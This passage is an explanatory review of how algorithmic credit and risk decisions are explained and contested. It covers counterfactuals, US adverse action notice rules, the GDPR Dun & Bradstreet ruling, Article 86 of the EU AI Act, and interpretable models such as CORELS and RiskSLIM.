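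A bank may have many possible reasons to choose from when it explains a credit decision. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person using a common type of black-box model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from a model made of decision trees, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression. The bank's choice of model therefore also affects which reasons are available.

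Companies can also deliberately make explanations hide a model's bias. They can do this without saying anything false, by choosing which explanations to disclose. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that auditors could rarely detect such selection, even with full access to the explanation procedure, because valid explanations already vary so much. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to catch selection afterwards.

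Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This is a serious problem for anyone asking which factors mattered most, since attribution methods can give conflicting answers. It matters much less to someone asking whether changing one particular factor would have changed the outcome. For a fixed model and an exact change, that question has a definite answer, which the bank can't alter by switching explanation methods. The answer can be evidence if the applicant picks the factor, whereas an answer about a factor the bank picks may be true but useless to the applicant.

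*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a good reason not to rest a legal challenge on such an explanation, but the objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model.

An examiner can check a bank's explanations only if they can submit test cases. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access could ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. They acknowledge that researchers still don't know how much such tests can establish. Direct testing makes sense for an examiner with time and suitable data, but most applicants have no examiner working for them. An examiner can also learn what to test from an odd reason in an explanation, as with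 the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

### Costs and alternatives

Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that explanation has drawbacks. Doctors who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would make fewer mistakes but see fewer patients, so hospitals require this of new doctors but not of experienced ones. Building explanations into software takes engineering work, which burdens small companies more. A firm that had to make its toaster explain why the bread was ready might drop the feature. Developers might also reject an accurate model because they couldn't reduce it to factors that people understand, or staff might overrule the model and make a worse decision that was easier to defend.

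They would still accept a slightly less accurate loan model if people could verify that it didn't discriminate. But they admit that there is little data on how much of a burden explanations impose, so the claim that a human-like standard is manageable is mostly a judgement.

They also describe other ways to hold the users of AI systems to account:

| Tool | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
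| Theoretical guarantee | Prove that a system always has some property, such as counting votes by an agreed method | Few real problems can be specified exactly |
| Statistical evidence | Measure error rates and differences between groups | It can't settle blame in a single case, and some harm may have to happen first |
| Strict liability | Make whoever caused an injury pay, whatever their reasons | It needs an injury that people can identify |
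| Explanation | Show whether a factor affected a particular decision | It costs money and may restrict the choice of model |

Strict liability, which already applies to badly designed products in the US, works well for accidents. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the victim can be compensated without anyone explaining the software. But lenders are entitled to refuse some applicants, so someone first has to show that a particular refusal was wrong, which often requires knowing the reasons for it.

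### Records and audits instead of individual reasons

An applicant who receives a perfectly clear explanation may still wonder whether the lender really followed the rule it describes. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing the source code wouldn't settle this. The code of a machine-learning system shows how it learns, not what it has learned, and publishing the rule for choosing tax audits would help people evade them. They want agencies to guarantee procedural regularity, which means fixing a rule before knowing whom it will affect and applying the same rule to everyone. An agency could prove this without revealing the rule:

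1. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule. This is a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope, because it reveals nothing about the rule but prevents the agency from replacing it later.
2. For each decision, it publishes commitments to the person's data and to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the sealed rule and the sealed data produce the sealed outcome, without seeing any of them.
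4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

If the rule involves chance, as a visa lottery does, the agency must also set its random numbers in a way that no interested party controls. Otherwise an official could rerun the program until a favoured applicant won.

A similar proof could show that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. This would answer one of the questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider useful, without requiring the applicant to trust the lender. But the techniques can be inefficient for some applications, and Kroll and colleagues concede that following a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. They also doubt that outside tests are enough, because an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs learns little about untested cases or about why two results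 differ. So they want developers to design systems from the start to allow later review.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale object to relying on individuals at all, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, just as few people read the privacy policies they agree to. They call the belief that a right to explanation will give people control a "transparency fallacy", and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they describe the danger as "an illusion of remedy".

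Many harms also fall on groups, and nobody can see them by looking at one decision. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of women and 30% of equally qualified men. Each woman may receive reasons that look sensible. Someone has to compare many applications to see the difference, and the gap reaches twice its standard error only with about 180 women and 180 men. Kroll and colleagues add that people who check only their own decisions have no reason to report errors in their favour.

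Edwards and Veale would rather have developers assess a system's likely effects before using it, have independent bodies certify it, and let regulators or charities examine it as a whole. They acknowledge that assessments can turn into form-filling, that privacy seals have a poor record, and that data-protection regulators already have too much to do. A company could satisfy such requirements on paper without improving its decisions, which is much the same complaint they make about explanations.

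### What someone contesting a decision needs

Group statistics can't show whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused. If the lender in the example had refused women at the same rate as men, a quarter of the women it refused would have got loans, but the statistics don't show which ones. A verified record can still contain errors. If an applicant's file lists the wrong income, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the lender had correctly applied its rule to that figure. To challenge the refusal, the applicant needs to know that income was a factor and that the correct figure would have changed the result.

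Stewart argues that a reason alone is not enough for accountability, because someone told that their credit history was "insufficient" can't check how the lender assessed it or whether a correction would have helped. Stewart examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for those who had none. Stewart counted any settlement of at least $50,000 as a success.

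These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong cases may be more likely to sue and to obtain evidence. One researcher classified all the cases and counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim. This rule probably moved stronger cases into that group. Another 17 cases without access were still unresolved. Access doesn't guarantee success either. Challengers lost all six cases against online platforms despite full access, because US law shielded the platforms from liability.

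Stewart proposes a right to test a decision before going to court. The person affected could submit changed inputs and see whether the outcome changed, without seeing the code. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would do this for them. Such a right could have given Rodríguez the evidence he lacked. It also answers much of the objection from Bordt and colleagues, because the applicant, not the lender, chooses which factor to change. A commitment of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe could confirm that the lender was running the same model it used for the original decision.

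A lender would probably want to limit the number of tests so that others can't reconstruct its model. If the model uses 20 features, an applicant could change any one of them or any pair, and many features could take several new values. An applicant with only ten tests would need the lender's stated reasons to decide which changes to test first, even if those reasons were too selective to serve as evidence themselves.

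## What the law requires people to be told

An applicant can insist on reasons only where the law requires the lender to give them. US law has required this for credit decisions since the 1970s. In the EU, two newer rights also cover many other decisions, though it is unclear whether people can use one of them yet.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain | Whether it has to match the model |
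|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The lender | An applicant it refuses | Its principal reasons | Yes |
| EU data-protection law | The organisation in control of the personal data | Someone subject to a fully automated decision | Which data it used, and how | Yes |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | The organisation using the system | Someone whom the decision seriously affects | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not stated |

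### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application. The lender must give the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. This duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit and some refusals to increase it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B and an official interpretation of it.

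Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind the duty. Lenders who have to state their reasons should be less willing to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short, so they can improve their application or correct an error. Untrue reasons would serve neither purpose, so the official interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason.

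This rule requires explanations to be faithful to the model that made the decision. Suppose a lender fits a surrogate model that correctly predicts every refusal but relies on income, which the real model never receives. A notice that gave income as a reason would break the rule.

An accurate notice can still be uninformative, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that rates people with two to four years in a job above those with five. A notice could truthfully give "length of employment" as the reason, and the applicant wouldn't know whether the time was too short or too long.

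Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. These can produce different notices, as with this invented applicant:

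| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| Card balances | 15 | 23 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 12 |

If each notice gives two reasons, the first method selects payment history and card balances, and the second selects length of credit history and payment history. Both notices name factors that the lender scored.

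Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. In a black-box model, the effect of one factor may depend on all the others, so the lender first has to choose an attribution method to divide the result among them. That choice can change which reasons the applicant sees, as the earlier credit-notice example showed. The rules require these reasons to be accurate but provide no way to test their accuracy for a black-box model.

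### Changes to the US rules since 2022

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB took the position that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. On that view, a lender can't excuse an inaccurate notice by saying that nobody understands its model.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons whatever kind of model they use. Without the agency's explicit statement about complex algorithms, some lenders may become less careful.

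A final rule of April 2026 made a bigger change by removing the effects test from Regulation B. That test had allowed challenges to lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The rule kept the notice duty and the ban on deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that notices mainly discourage this direct kind of discrimination, so they still serve their original purpose. But individual notices can't show a gap in refusal rates between groups, such as women and equally qualified men. Regulation B dealt with such gaps through the effects test, which a better notice can't replace.

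The federal notice also covers only credit. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, applies to a wider range of significant decisions that companies make by automated profiling. Consumers can ask why the profiling led to the decision and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. They can review the data and, if it was wrong, have the company correct it and reconsider the decision. Glenn Rodríguez needed a similar right to correction and reconsideration when he found the mistake on his COMPAS form, although the act binds companies, not parole boards. The act also exempts much of the financial data that federal law already regulates, so many refused borrowers still depend on the federal notice.

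### The EU right to information about the logic involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, both through notices from the organisation and through their right to see the data it holds on them.

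For years it was unclear how much this required. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights by itself. So an organisation could argue that it owed people only a general description of its system, not an explanation of their own case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), describes how an Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least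 by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The court in Vienna that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

The judges ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. They suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

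A lender could do all this in a few sentences for the small loan model in the first section. The lender would explain that the model used the applicant's income and repayment record, that a problem with either added points and having both problems added more, and that the applicant would have got the loan without the past default.

Disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough, because the court did not consider that a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A file of a neural network's millions of learned numbers would describe the model exactly, but a customer couldn't use it to find out whether the company had recorded a debt that was never hers. The explanation has to be both accurate and understandable, and a short text about a complicated model can easily fail to be one or the other.

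Common post-hoc methods probably cannot meet this standard. LIME, for instance, describes a simple model fitted near one case, not the procedure the company applied. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring, and that the law should interpret "explanation" broadly, under the heading of "justifiable AI". A counterfactual is more likely to meet the standard, since the company can check it by running the model on the changed data. But the company may still choose which change to mention, and Bordt and colleagues' objection about explanations from an opponent applies to that choice.

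### Trade secrets and the limits of the ruling

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court ruled without learning how COMPAS used gender.

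This procedure also lets someone outside the company check the explanation. The summary at the head of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case. Whether a check works will depend on the authority's technical skill. A court that receives only a formula might confirm that the formula exists but be unable to tell whether the company used it for this customer.

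The Court of Justice's ruling interprets EU law, and the Austrian court has to apply that interpretation to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must send. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue. Three years passed between the Vienna court's request and the ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 contract for that long, which supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individuals to enforce such rights.

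A larger gap concerns decisions in which a person takes part. If an employee looks at a credit score, weighs other evidence and then refuses the application, the decision is not solely automated, and the company can argue that it owes no explanation of the logic.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. Its Article 86 covers any decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. *Article 86*, the consolidated text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), not on the company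 that developed it.

The right has several limits:

- The system must be on the list in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education, policing, migration, credit scoring and the courts. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
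- Other EU or national laws can create exceptions.
- Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The first limit excludes many medical systems. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under a different annex because it is a medical device, so a patient whose doctor relied on an X-ray network would generally have no claim under Article 86. Because of the last limit, someone in the position of Dun & Bradstreet's customer would normally have to use the GDPR.

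Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to be faithful. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), the European Consumer Organisation argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should apply to Article 86 too, partly because the two laws use the same wording. The wording is only similar, since the GDPR requires "meaningful information" and Article 86 "meaningful explanations". BEUC's stronger argument is that the Court of Justice worked out what an explanation must contain from its purpose, which was to let people use their other rights, and an inaccurate explanation would defeat that purpose under either law.

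BEUC also hopes that explanations will help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or poor validation, and complain to the authorities. That seems optimistic, because reasons for individual decisions would probably not have revealed that the health-risk score predicted cost. An explanation is more likely to reveal a wrong entry in someone's file. BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to require them to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

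Deployers may not know enough to explain a system they bought. Article 13 addresses this by requiring developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply standard documentation for this purpose, which deployers could use to write explanations for the people affected.

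### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the amendments did not change it. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

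*Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026), a German law firm's guide, supports this reading of the amendments in general, though it does not discuss Article 86. It warns companies not to assume that every provision has been postponed, and to check the date for each one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead says that the right follows the timetable for high-risk systems and so takes effect in practice on 2 December 2027. One argument for this is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. That isn't conclusive, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Lawmakers also could have set a special date for Article 86, as they did for several other provisions.

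The transitional rule in Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new date, the AI Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. On a literal reading, this exempts almost every system now in use. A bank with a credit model already on the market would owe no explanation under Article 86 today, and might never owe one if the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

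The transitional rule can also be read more narrowly. According to the introductory text to the amendments, it is meant to give developers more time and spare them new certification, neither of which has much to do with a refused applicant's right to an explanation. Until a court decides, Article 86 is best described as formally in application but open to dispute when used against existing systems.

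Even on the reading most favourable to applicants, the right currently lacks support. Article 13 is in the postponed part of the Act, so deployers could owe explanations more than a year before developers have to give them the necessary information. People may also have nowhere to complain. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that a year after the August 2025 deadline, several member states had not appointed all the authorities meant to supervise AI systems.

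The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included the AI amendments as well as changes to data-protection law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German security company usd, the other parts of the package are still going through the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Until then, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling remains the strongest basis in the EU for demanding an explanation of a fully automated decision.

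## Whether interpretable models can replace black boxes

Both US credit law and the EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling require explanations that match the model, which is hard to guarantee when a separate method produces them. A lender could avoid this problem by using a model that people can follow directly. Rudin argues that such models should be the normal choice for high-stakes decisions, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

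### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations

Rudin claims that no post-hoc explanation can match a black box completely, and that even an accurate one may leave out how the model uses its information. She shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the image the network used, but not why that part suggests a dog or a flute. Readers can't see this problem when researchers show only the map for the correct answer.

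Black boxes are also hard to combine with facts outside the data. If a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, a judge who knows that COMPAS ignores the current charge still can't decide how large an adjustment is reasonable without knowing how much the other factors count.

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes depends on her claim that interpretable models are usually just as accurate. Without that claim, her other points show only that black boxes have drawbacks, which a hospital might accept in return for better predictions.

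### Whether a partial explanation is false

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. Her example is a surrogate model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and people who don't know which cases those are can't trust it for any given case.

Someone with access to both models can partly answer this by checking whether they agree on the applicant's own case. But this check can miss a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reasons, as ProPublica's regression of COMPAS scores may have done.

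An explanation can also be true but incomplete, like a correct counterfactual that mentions only one of an applicant's two problems. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) describe a measure of completeness called explanatory potential, which is the extent to which the evidence behind an explanation, such as a subset of a network's parameters, accounts for the model's predictions. An explanation whose evidence covers only 70% of the calculation may still be correct about that part.

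Rudin's premise is right about surrogates that claim to describe a whole model, but not about every explanation. She suggests calling these surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and renaming them would remove the false claim while keeping the useful information. Incomplete explanations can still mislead people if the missing part matters. The advantage of an interpretable model is that anyone can look up what a short explanation left out.

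### How CORELS proves that a rule list is optimal

Older algorithms build decision trees and rule lists one condition at a time, and don't reconsider earlier choices except to prune some of them at the end. Rudin says that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer methods search for the model that minimises its error plus a penalty on its size:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$$

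Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, such as all rule lists, and the sum counts the model's mistakes on $n$ training cases. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for model size. If it is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solved this problem for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. On ProPublica's data from Broward County, they had about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form about 25 billion different lists of five conditions, so CORELS has to rule out most lists without checking them:

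1. It starts with an empty list, adds one rule at a time, and remembers the best complete list so far.
2. For each partial list $p$ with $K$ rules, it counts the mistakes those rules already make. Later rules can't undo these mistakes, because the first rule that applies decides the case. This gives a lower limit on the objective $R$ for every longer list that begins with $p$:

$$b(p) = \frac{\text{mistakes made by the rules in } p}{n} + \lambda K \;\le\; R(\text{any list that starts with } p)$$

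3. If this limit is no better than the best complete list so far, it discards $p$ and every list that starts with it.
4. When no partial lists remain, the best list found must be optimal.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005 and the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, so its total is 0.345. If a partial list's two rules already misclassify 34% of people, its lower limit is 0.35, so CORELS can discard it and all its extensions.

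Other shortcuts reduce the search further. Each rule must apply to at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases, which here means at least 32 of 6,217 people. Otherwise it can't prevent enough mistakes to offset the penalty for adding it. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the better one. According to Rudin, CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

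The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty. It doesn't show that the list will be the most accurate for new defendants, or that no other kind of interpretable model would do better.

### Three rules beside COMPAS

This is one of the lists that CORELS found for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
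2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the rules applies, the prediction is no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two points from one part to another, so the half-point difference means little. Neither is very accurate, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

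The comparison slightly favours CORELS, which was trained on data from people in the same county. The comparison also reduces the 1-to-10 COMPAS score to a yes or no, which discards information. Both accuracy figures come from ProPublica's data, in which a processing mistake raised the reoffending rate. The result is still good evidence that the long COMPAS questionnaire did not make its yes-or-no predictions noticeably more accurate in Broward County.

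The rules CORELS produced were readable but still unfair. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the optimal lists used it. Yet the lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS did. The rules use age and number of past crimes, and the Black defendants tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

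But people can see the rules they are arguing about. These rules predict that a 20-year-old man with no record will be arrested, and the prediction changes on his 21st birthday. They also show exactly how sex affects the prediction. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court never learned how COMPAS used sex.

### Scoring systems and additive models

In a scoring system, a person adds up a few whole-number points. Such systems date back at least to 1928, when the criminologist Burgess created one to predict parole violations. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors still use hundreds of scoring systems.

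RiskSLIM, a machine-learning algorithm that Rudin describes, chooses the points by solving

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0]$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of person $i$, $b_j$ is the points for that feature, and $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the outcome. The first term is the loss that logistic regression minimises, and the second charges $\lambda$ for each feature used.

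Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression to get a scoring system often makes it less accurate. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, even though together they would have added 1.2 to the log-odds. Trying every combination of points isn't possible, since 20 features with 21 possible values each give about $10^{26}$ scoring systems. RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss function with flat planes that never rise above it, so the minimum of the approximation is a lower limit on the true minimum. It refines the approximation and splits up the range of possible points until it has an optimal or nearly optimal solution. This can take only minutes with a moderate number of features, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

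One RiskSLIM model uses five items, all about prior arrests or age at release, to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for being between 18 and 24, for a predicted 73.1% risk of arrest. At age 30, the same record scores one point, and the risk is 50%. From age 40, the model subtracts a point, which lowers the risk to 26.9%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

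Additive models are more flexible than linear models. In a linear model, each year of age changes the score by the same amount. An additive model, such as the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, gives each feature its own curve. In an additive model of reoffending, the predicted risk can fall during a person's twenties and then level off.

Without extra terms for pairs of features, an additive model can't capture interactions. It couldn't reproduce the scores of the lender in the first section, who gave 2 extra points to applicants with both a low income and a past default. But without those points, these applicants would score 3 instead of 5 and still be refused, so every decision would stay the same.

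### Prototype networks and what their prototypes mean

For photographs, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer to an image classifier that learns a set of prototypes for each class, such as the head or feathers of a typical blue jay. The network measures how similar each part of a new image is to each prototype, and adds up the results:

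$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j(x)$$

Here $s_j(x)$ is the greatest similarity between any part of the image $x$ and prototype $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is how strongly that prototype counts towards class $c$. In one example, the network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because parts of it resemble four patches from photographs of that species. These similarities are part of the network's calculation, unlike a post-hoc heat map. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

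The meaning of the similarities is less clear. The earlier layers, which turn each patch into a list of numbers, are still a deep neural network. Two patches may get similar numbers because both show a striped head, or because they share a colour, a texture or a trace of the same camera. The viewer sees two heads and assumes that the network compared heads. Even Rudin writes only that one prototype in the sparrow example "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". She complains that heat maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it, and a weaker form of this complaint applies to prototypes. Someone could test whether a prototype depends on colour by changing the colour of the bird's head, keeping its shape, and checking whether the similarity falls.

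This limits what prototypes can reveal about shortcuts. Rudin says that an interpretable or even an explainable model would have exposed the X-ray network's reliance on marks in the image. A prototype showing a metal token in the corner would probably have made a doctor suspicious, but a patch of lung with a scanner's faint traces would have looked like a sensible prototype.

The problem is smaller when the inputs already have a clear meaning. Pinto and Paquette trained a network to detect students who "game" maths software by guessing or extracting answers from its hints. Each input records whether a student did something specific at one step, such as entering a similar answer twice in a row. The training objective includes the penalty

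$$\sum_w |w^2 - w|$$

which is zero only when every weight $w$ in the pattern-matching layer is 0 or 1. Each pattern then lists which actions must occur at which step. The network had room for 2,048 patterns, however, and nobody can keep that many in mind, so a model can have readable parts and still be hard to follow as a whole.

### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin's explanation of why accurate interpretable models are common relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose training error $\hat{L}$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the best model, $\hat{f}$:

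$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. The argument is that a large set of varied models probably includes a simple one. Suppose 1% of all models in the class are accurate, and the simple models are like a random sample of the class. The chance that none of 526 simple models is accurate is then $0.99^{526}$, or about 0.5%.

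Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, so they also prove a result that doesn't assume random sampling. It requires that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes to a model have only small effects on its error. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate regions of similar models, each region contains a simple model that is also accurate. They admit these conditions are hard to check for most methods and data. The argument doesn't apply to rules about a few pixels in a photograph, because such rules aren't close to any accurate model.

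To test the theory, the team trained five kinds of model on 38 public datasets: logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees for each training split, with a margin of 5 percentage points. Whenever the ratio was large, all five methods performed within about 5 points of one another, and they did about as well on new data as in training. The methods sometimes performed equally well when the ratio was small, too.

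A "large" ratio meant that about one tree in $10^{39}$ or $10^{40}$ was accurate. Nobody would find one by picking simple trees at random, so the argument must rely on simple models being close to accurate ones. Semenova and colleagues point out that their way of counting possible models can make the ratio look too small. The margin is also generous, allowing up to 500 more mistakes than the best model makes over 10,000 loan decisions.

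*Interpretable Machine Learning* draws a rule of thumb from these results: if very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model is worth looking for. If those algorithms include logistic regression or a small tree, a suitable simple model may already have been found. The rule is more useful when only complicated methods have been tried, or when someone wants a model with special properties, such as a predicted risk that never falls as debts rise.

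### Noise and the amount of data

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems, where people with identical records can have different outcomes. If 60 of 100 defendants with the same recorded features are arrested again, no model using only those features can be right about more than 60 of the 100. Rudin classes image and language tasks as non-noisy (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair) and accepts that very complex networks dominate them.

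*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains how noise can favour simple models. Random outcomes make it easier for a flexible model to fit chance patterns in the training data, so it does worse on new cases. Developers respond by choosing a simpler class of models, in which accurate models usually make up a larger share.

This argument depends on the amount of data. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard result for a class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ models. With probability $1-\delta$, no model's error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than

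$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table shows this limit in percentage points, with $\delta$ at 5%.

| Number of possible models | 6,217 training cases | 10 million training cases |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{6}$ | 3.7 | 0.09 |
| $10^{60}$ | 10.7 | 0.27 |

With 6,217 cases, the larger class has to fit the training data much better to be worth the risk. With 10 million, the difference almost disappears, and a complex model could use patterns that a simple one can't represent. These are worst-case limits, so real gaps may be smaller. Rudin says that complex neural networks haven't made much progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That seems too strong for a bank with millions of customers. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but the remaining pattern may still be complicated.

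### Different models for the same person

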